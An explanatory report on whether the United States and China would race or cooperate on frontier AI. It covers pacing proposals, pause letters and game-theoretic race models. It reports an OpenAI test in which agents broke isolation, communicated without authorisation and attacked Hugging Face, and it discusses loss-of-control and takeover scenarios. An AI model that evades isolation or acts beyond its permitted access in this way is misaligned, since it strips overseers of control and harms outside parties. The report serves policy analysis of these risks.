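# Would the United States and China Race or Cooperate on AI, and Would a Western Lead Survive a Pause?

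## Background: the frontier, the rivals and the proposals to slow down

The frontier is the set of most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. American companies build these systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Both governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national strength. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged his own industry to slow down because its systems were improving faster than anyone could make them safe. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, agreed within days, The Indian Express reported. The United States therefore has two aims that may conflict: to keep its lead, measured in months of progress, and to build the technology carefully.

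### How a frontier model comes about

Work on a large language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and a program repeatedly corrects those numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage, when a model develops its basic abilities. Anyone who has the finished numbers, called the model weights, can run or alter the model without paying to train it again. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore guard their weights against theft, while many Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

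Further training turns the text predictor into something useful. In one common method, which Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* explains, hired workers judge the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also give models practice tasks in programming or mathematics and reward success. Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what people actually want, also happens at this stage. The developer then tests the model, uses it inside the company and releases it to customers. Months can pass between the end of training and the release, so the best model on sale is not always the best in existence.

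All of this takes compute, the computing power for training, running and researching AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. In an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly four each year, but that total spending still rises because a smarter model is worth more to its owner than a cheaper one. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $25 million in a year and about $6 million in two years. A company with modest compute can therefore reach last year's frontier cheaply and still be far behind this year's. Compute also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many copies of a finished model it can use.

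Those copies increasingly work on AI itself. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This loop, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, is called recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, has not happened yet, but Amodei thinks it could come soon.

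The danger that worries him most here is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. The standard example in 2026 is an incident at OpenAI in July, during a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) were supposed to work in isolation from one another. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports these figures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* relays OpenAI's explanation that the models had become fixated on solving the test and inferred that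 Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

The incident fits only half of the definition, since people could still stop the agents. Nobody was harmed and the damage was small. Amodei's argument depends on extrapolation. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned could take over computers across the internet. This is one executive's forecast, though he is better placed than most to make it.

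### The West and China

"The West" here means a handful of companies in the United States and their suppliers in a few other countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading models, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. In September 2026 the blogger Alberto judged, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI alone dominated progress at the frontier. By early December the models on sale included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all mentioned in a weekly round-up by the blogger thezvi.

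Allies matter mainly for hardware. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. South Korean firms supply much of the memory. American export controls, which legally restrict selling chips, chipmaking machines or access to them abroad, therefore work well only when foreign governments and companies cooperate.

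The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous abroad in early 2025, when Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was perhaps joining the small group of companies able to train frontier models. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, Moonshot AI the Kimi models and Zhipu the GLM models. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi also train large models. All these companies are at a disadvantage in hardware. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity.

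Neither side is a single actor. American companies compete with one another for customers and staff at least as hard as they compete with China, and Chinese companies do the same at home. People who speak of "the West" slowing down may mean one company, all American companies, or every country that could build a frontier AI system.

### Four kinds of slowing down

The word "slowdown" covers at least four measures, and they cost a leader very different things.

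A pause is a period in which a developer or country stops making its most capable AI systems more capable. Existing models stay in use, and research into their safety can continue. The best-known proposal is the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023, but no company carried it out.

Pacing means that developers continue to improve AI, but deliberately more slowly than they could. Amodei writes that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic, for example, moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued smaller-scale research. UA.News notes that this research will make up for part of the lost time.

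In a release delay, a company withholds a finished model from the public without slowing its research. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2022 with the first version of its chatbot Claude, because Amodei wanted more safety testing and feared setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Governments can also impose release delays. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full launch of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company loses customers during such a delay, but progress at the frontier need not slow, because the company can keep using the model internally, even to build the next one.

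A hold on AI research closes that gap by barring a company, for a fixed time, from using a new model to make later models more capable. The company may still finish the model and use it for other purposes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day hold that exempts work on safety and security. Amodei wants a law that would impose a hold of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

Outsiders can verify only some of these measures. Anyone can tell whether a product is on sale, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects. Nor will outsiders see when pretraining starts. The exemption in the 14-day hold is also hard to check, because the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. A competitor deciding whether to slow down in return must rely almost entirely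 on the company's word.

### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's essays

The first proposal to attract wide attention came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. On 22 March 2023, its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also called for developers and independent experts to spend the six months working on shared safety protocols, with outside audits.

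More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected one, and that executives could not stop because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". The letter does not mention China or any other country. Its signatories treated the problem as competition between laboratories.

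By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had warned in Pacing the Frontier (2026) that the automation of AI research might push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. They wrote that every company and every country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

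The letter asks for a way to slow AI development, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. This distinction made the coalition possible. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The Decoder points to disagreements in the signatories' published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed on the grounds that a plan is better than panic in a crisis. Some critics found the letter too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets readers think of manageable faults when many signatories have human extinction in mind.

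According to Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI laboratory signed the letter. Senior people were heavily over-represented among the signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei. The letter is therefore good evidence that senior researchers are worried, but weak evidence about the workforce as a whole.

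Amodei's September essay turned the request into a plan with three steps.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company admits independent examiners and gives them access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they may publish what they find. The company can black out sensitive material but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
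2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to restrain output can fall foul of antitrust law, so this step needs the government's help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all, so far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would begin with narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. The most ambitious item is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

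Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, but to nothing else in the plan. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this lets others watch the company but does not slow it down. The criticism is fair, but without some such inspection no company could know whether its competitors were keeping to an agreed pace.

Amodei, who now favors slowing down, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares using them to study the alignment of powerful AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. He thinks that spending an extra year or two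 on that research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

This is a persuasive account of laboratory research but a less persuasive answer to the 2023 letter. Its signatories also wanted time to establish new regulators, audits and legal liability, none of which had to wait for more capable models. Amodei now asks for much of this himself. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, proposes American legislation built on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

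Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Not all of these reasons depend on China. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has not said whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the obstacle is diplomatic; otherwise, he would oppose a pause even if Beijing agreed to one.

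### The dilemma

A company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found a shared view across the American industry in July that the pace of AI development might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no single laboratory could risk going first. In principle, Congress could solve this problem among American companies by passing a law that binds all of them on the same day, which need not change who leads.

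No such authority stands over the United States and China. Amodei therefore thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, as Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) summarises his position, because Chinese projects would pass them if they slowed any further. Others, thezvi among them, think the lead is larger than Amodei supposes and leaves more room to slow down. Both sides accept that a follower may catch up while the leader spends time on safety. Slowing down may reduce the danger from American companies' own systems but let a rival that has promised nothing take the lead, while pressing on may preserve their lead but make them the first to build systems they cannot control.

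## What makes a contest an arms race, and when rivals cooperate

The difficulty of this dilemma depends on what the United States and China are competing for. Two countries that want to sell the same product behave differently from two countries that fear each other, even if both pairs buy the same chips.

### Arms races, markets and security dilemmas

In an arms race, each side builds up its power because the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* that new weapons can strengthen a state relative to its adversary, so the adversary must keep pace to maintain its position. Each side wants to be ahead, or at least not behind, and fears that the other will use a lead against it. One side's gain in relative power is the other's loss, but security is not zero-sum. If both sides double their arsenals, they spend more money without becoming safer.

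Commercial competitors want profit and fear losing customers. A company takes some of its sales from its rivals, but the market can also grow, so OpenAI and Anthropic can both get richer in the same year. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but its staff can find other jobs.

In a security dilemma, two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. One arms for defence, the other cannot be sure of that motive and arms in return, and both become less secure. AI is prone to this kind of misreading. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

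The contest between the United States and China has elements of all three. American and Chinese companies compete for customers, while each government worries about what the other might do with the same technology.

### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Game theory describes a contest by listing what each player receives for every combination of choices. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, or to restrain themselves. For illustration, suppose each government values winning alone at 100, mutual restraint at 80, an even race at 50 and falling behind at 0. In each cell, the American payoff comes first.

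**Prisoner's dilemma: no risk of disaster**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 80, 80 | 0, 100 |
| **US races** | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 100 by racing and 80 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 50, although both would prefer the 80 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back does little here unless someone can enforce it.

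Now suppose both governments believe that if either or both of them race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that strikes both countries, which each values at −100. Racing alone is then worth 60, because it offers an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 100. The other payoffs fall in the same way, except for mutual restraint, which carries no such risk.

**Stag hunt, or assurance game: a 20% risk in any race**

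| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 80, 80 | −20, 60 |
| **US races** | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together and none of them runs off after a hare. A country now does better to hold back if the other does (80 rather than 60), but it still does better to race if the other races (20 rather than −20). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a government should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

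One game changes into the other when the chance of disaster, *d*, reaches 10%. Racing alone against a restrained rival is worth 100 − 200*d*, which at that point equals 80, the value of mutual restraint. Below 10%, each government prefers to race even if it is certain that the other will not, and above 10% it prefers restraint if the other is restrained too. The threshold depends on how a government values the outcomes. One that regards disaster as nine times as bad as victory is good (−900) should switch at 2%, while one that values mutual restraint at only 60 should switch at 20%.

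Cooperation requires both governments to believe the risk is above the threshold. If Washington believes it is 20% and Beijing believes it is 5%, Beijing races whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race as well, even though it considers the race reckless.

The third game arises when it is much more dangerous for both countries to race than for only one to, perhaps because they push each other to skip tests. For example, the risk might be 5% if one country races and 50% if both do.

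**Chicken: a 5% risk with one racer, 50% with two**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 80, 80 | −5, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, −5 | −25, −25 |

The game of chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, so each tries to convince the other that it will race regardless. If the risk from a single racer were also 20%, each side would do best to hold back whatever its rival did, and neither would need a treaty.

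*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out a fuller version in which one country may be ahead. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, racing is, by its formulas, the only stable outcome if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between those thresholds, the game is a stag hunt.

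Their most uncomfortable result comes from an uneven contest, in which the leader would win nine times in ten if both countries behaved alike. If a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, the leader's best choice is to pause and the laggard's is to race, which is exactly the outcome American critics of a pause fear. The leader is likely to win even at a careful pace, so it has little reason to accept the danger, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners.

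Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly, which would make a moratorium more attractive. Their evidence is thin, relying on opinion polls and official initiatives from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. These points affect how close one should think the thresholds are, but not the algebra.

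### Skill, enmity and knowledge of the rival

Competitors can choose from many degrees of care between racing and restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this by letting each competitor set its own level of safety.

1. Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. If *µ* is large, skill decides most races. If it is small, cutting corners does.
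2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety.
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Here *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster.

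Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the lower safety adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two bitter enemies, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, choose a safety level of one half, so their race ends in disaster half the time.

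The reasoning changes when every team knows every other team's skill. Suppose the best team leads the second by *Δ* and chooses a safety level of *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so its AI would work with a probability of less than *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. A larger lead raises this limit and lets the leader be more careful, which is the formal core of the argument that the West must stay ahead in order to be safe.

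Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The race is also safer when skill matters more. If *µ* rises to 2 for the two bitter enemies, the chances of disaster in the first row fall to 0%, 33% and 42%.

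In every case in the table, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because teams that learn they are weak or nearly tied have a reason to cut corners. This complicates diplomacy, since rivals who want to trust each other must usually reveal something. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of agreements. Inspectors may be able to reduce this problem by confirming that a country is keeping to a limit without revealing how good its best models are.

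The percentages are unreliable as forecasts because the model assumes that every team must build the AI, that none can wait for better safety methods, and that all know exactly how much risk a shortcut adds, though real companies can't calculate this. The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes, and they suggest that an agreement among American companies would help even without China, because it would reduce the number of separate competitors.

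### When a laggard gambles on safety

The alternative to taking a risk is often to wait, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes that option in its model. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The closer the deployed version is to the limit of the state's knowledge, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely.

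A laggard waits if enmity is moderate, or if it is so far behind that even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A laggard that is more hostile and just capable enough to have a chance is dangerous, because it deploys its AI before understanding it. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can hope to win fairly, and those far behind give up, but one who is slightly too far back can win only by cutting across the field. The overall risk may therefore fall when a competitor in that position catches up, but it may rise if the competitor was previously too weak to try. A shrinking American lead could make the contest more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile China is and what it could achieve with the models it already has.

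Safety research has a similarly mixed effect in this model, because states may respond to a safer technology by using a more powerful version of it. In one example with fairly low enmity and one side ahead, both states deploy their strongest version at once if an attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. When the risk is above roughly 20%, they can settle on both holding back, and the overall danger is lower. A modest improvement in safety can therefore increase the overall danger by leading rivals to deploy technology they would otherwise have held back. Large improvements still help, and so do small ones between enemies who would have deployed the technology anyway.

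A leader might also reward the laggard for not gambling. *The IAEA Solution*, a related draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, since each side loses something of value by breaking it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want to end the contest by winning it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman respond to the case for racing to superintelligence by granting its premises. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence gains a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this,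 act rationally and put survival first. They argue that the reason for racing disappears if any of these assumptions is false, and that racing creates three dangers if they are all true.

War is the earliest danger, because a rival that sees its nuclear deterrent about to become useless has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Stealing the research would be less drastic, but it would also erase the lead. The leader is safe from both only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, if it can hide an enormous industrial project, or if its rivals think they may win. In that last case the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

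A successful project then has to keep control of the system it has built. A system able to defeat every military on earth would also be able to defeat its owner. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage is plausible only if capabilities jump very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Such a jump would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system.

Even if the AI system were perfectly controlled, the few people in charge of it would hold the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race to protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism might therefore end democracy in the United States.

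Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each side and a mutual race at 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and its restrained rival gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes clear which they meant.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This supports their claim that inspections could suffice even if they were far from perfect. But the earlier example required a two-thirds chance, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much worse one assumes a race is than restraint.

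Their own illustration shows how a rational government might still race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections or diplomacy brought the chance of China building it below 10%, abstaining would become the better choice.

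The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that it never shows the risk to be high enough. Katzke and Futerman write that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if the probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is "non-negligible". But a 5% chance of disaster is not negligible, and in the first example above it still leaves both countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Under Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, too, racing remains the only stable outcome if governments think the harm from losing control would be low enough. A decisive advantage would make an uncontrolled system more destructive, and a sudden jump would make it harder to control, but Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is, and without that probability we can't tell which game the countries are playing.

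The danger of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that a visible burst of AI self-improvement could change this. Supporters of a race weaken their own case if they use this argument, because leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to race towards it either. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the possibility that the greatest danger comes before human-level AI, when governments cannot tell how close anyone is to building it.

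A government may also want to lead for more ordinary reasons, such as better cyber defence or a stronger economy. Katzke and Futerman distinguish seeking a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence. Their argument is strong against a crash programme to dominate the world and much weaker against a policy of staying a year ahead. However, recursive self-improvement could turn that policy into a race to superintelligence, and Beijing might not be able to tell the two apart.

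### Can talk of a race start one?

If cooperation depends on expectations, what leaders say about each other matters. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to neglect safety, even if no race is under way.

The stag hunt suggests how speeches about an AI race could help cause one. Suppose Beijing would hold back if it thought the United States was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If American speeches lower that estimate to one half, racing becomes China's best reply, even if Washington was privately willing to hold back. Washington then sees China racing and concludes that the speeches were right. The speeches can also increase enmity, because a politician who has told voters that defeat would mean the end of freedom will accept more risk to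 avoid defeat.

Some evidence suggests that talk of a race weakens advocates of caution. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety guardrails. In the United States, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

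Some people who promote the idea of a race also profit from it. According to The New Yorker, which Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The profit motive is a reason to ask for independent evidence, though it does not make the claim false.

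It would count against the theory that talk creates the race if the competitive behaviour came first, because the language might then only describe it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy, and Transformer traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It would also count against the theory if Chinese spending and secrecy closely followed new American models or chip restrictions but did not change in response to speeches.

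A third problem is that the same rhetoric has accompanied opposite policies. Transformer itself reports that the Biden administration invoked the race to keep advanced chips from China, while the Trump administration invoked it to justify spreading American technology as widely as possible. The rhetoric therefore looks more like an all-purpose justification than a cause. Transformer's evidence that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy is mostly interviews and anecdotes, and the article's writer also co-wrote the academic paper behind it. The mechanism is plausible, and avoiding needless provocation has little downside, but gentler language might not end the competition.

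### How to recognise an arms race

Conduct is better evidence than speeches. The following signs help to separate an arms race from ordinary competition.

| What to watch | In an arms race | In ordinary competition |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The state pays for systems that no customer would buy | Investors pay and expect a profit |
| Compute | The state gathers chips into a national project | Companies bid against one another for chips |
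| Secrecy | The state classifies research and restricts researchers' travel | Companies guard trade secrets but publish papers and sometimes model weights |
| Trade | The state gives up sales to keep technology from the rival | Companies sell to the rival's customers |
| First users | The armed forces and spies get the best systems first | Paying customers get them first |
| Timing | Spending jumps after the rival's advances | Spending follows demand and cost |

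No single row is decisive. A government may subsidise chip factories to create jobs, and a company may withhold a model because it is dangerous. Cutting corners on safety is a poor test because companies also do it to win customers. Rendall and colleagues judge that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

A rival's reaction when the other side visibly slows down would be the best evidence of its motives. A country that raced out of fear should ease off once it can confirm the slowdown. One that wants to dominate should speed up and take the lead, while companies that care mainly about customers should carry on much as before.

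## How Washington and Beijing have behaved so far

Neither government has yet slowed its AI industry, so nobody knows how one would react if the other did. For now, the evidence is what each government says it wants, where the money goes, and what the two presidents agreed to when they met.

### The American aim is to win

President Trump describes AI as a contest with a single winner. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters on 20 November 2026, the day after he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's new name for all AI, so an American statement about SI may refer to ordinary chatbots and drones as well as machines far more capable than people.

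Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads much of the negotiation with China, told CNBC the same day that the United States "must stay ahead". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that reasons this way can never ease off, because every improvement in Chinese models becomes a reason to improve American ones.

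Trump accepts some regulation in principle. He told Fox News on 19 November that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. Yet he had just told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. These remarks are compatible if he will accept rules that he negotiates himself and that cost American companies little. His main domestic measure fits that reading. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditing, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary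 and does not commit anyone to slowing down.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Beijing's published plans focus on using AI everywhere, and much less on building the most powerful system. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed to the national "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. He described China as running several races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them, and to put them into robots and vehicles.

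Spending figures support him. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years, about two-thirds of what Microsoft alone spent in 2025. When Chan testified, the four biggest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Chinese state does spend heavily, but much of its effort goes elsewhere. Robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund, and the government subsidises makers of chipmaking equipment.

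What this shows depends on whether China chose its strategy or had no alternative. Chan thinks both are true, because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and capital and Beijing has its own priorities. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that China has not fallen behind on purpose. Leaders of its top laboratories complain openly about their lack of compute, and some have said they may never catch the Americans. If shortages are the main explanation, China could start racing once it has more chips, as American officials believe it already is.

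Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government admits to. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. China's military and security agencies also want AI for both attack and defence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that people in Washington are so convinced AGI will transform the world that they wonder whether China's talk of applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".

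A hidden programme is hard to rule out, but it would need chips, and the laboratories that work in the open say they have too few. China has also bought few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington is willing to license, which Bessent attributes to its effort to build its own chip industry. A government rushing to reach superintelligence would presumably buy every chip on offer, while one that expects to compete for decades might refuse them to avoid depending on a supplier that can cut it off. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a Chinese crash programme but only weakly against a long-term ambition to lead.

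China could focus on applications and still want to catch up, because a country that wants AI to discover drugs, write software and run factories will want the best models for those jobs. Chinese companies could get close to the frontier even if the government never decides to seek superintelligence.

The question also affects who should give way in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times reports that every major American developer is trying to reach AGI first, and raises the question of who is responsible for stopping if only the Americans are racing. Chinese diplomats can use that argument to ask for concessions while promising little. American officials have in mind the precedent of China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which they now think put American companies at a disadvantage.

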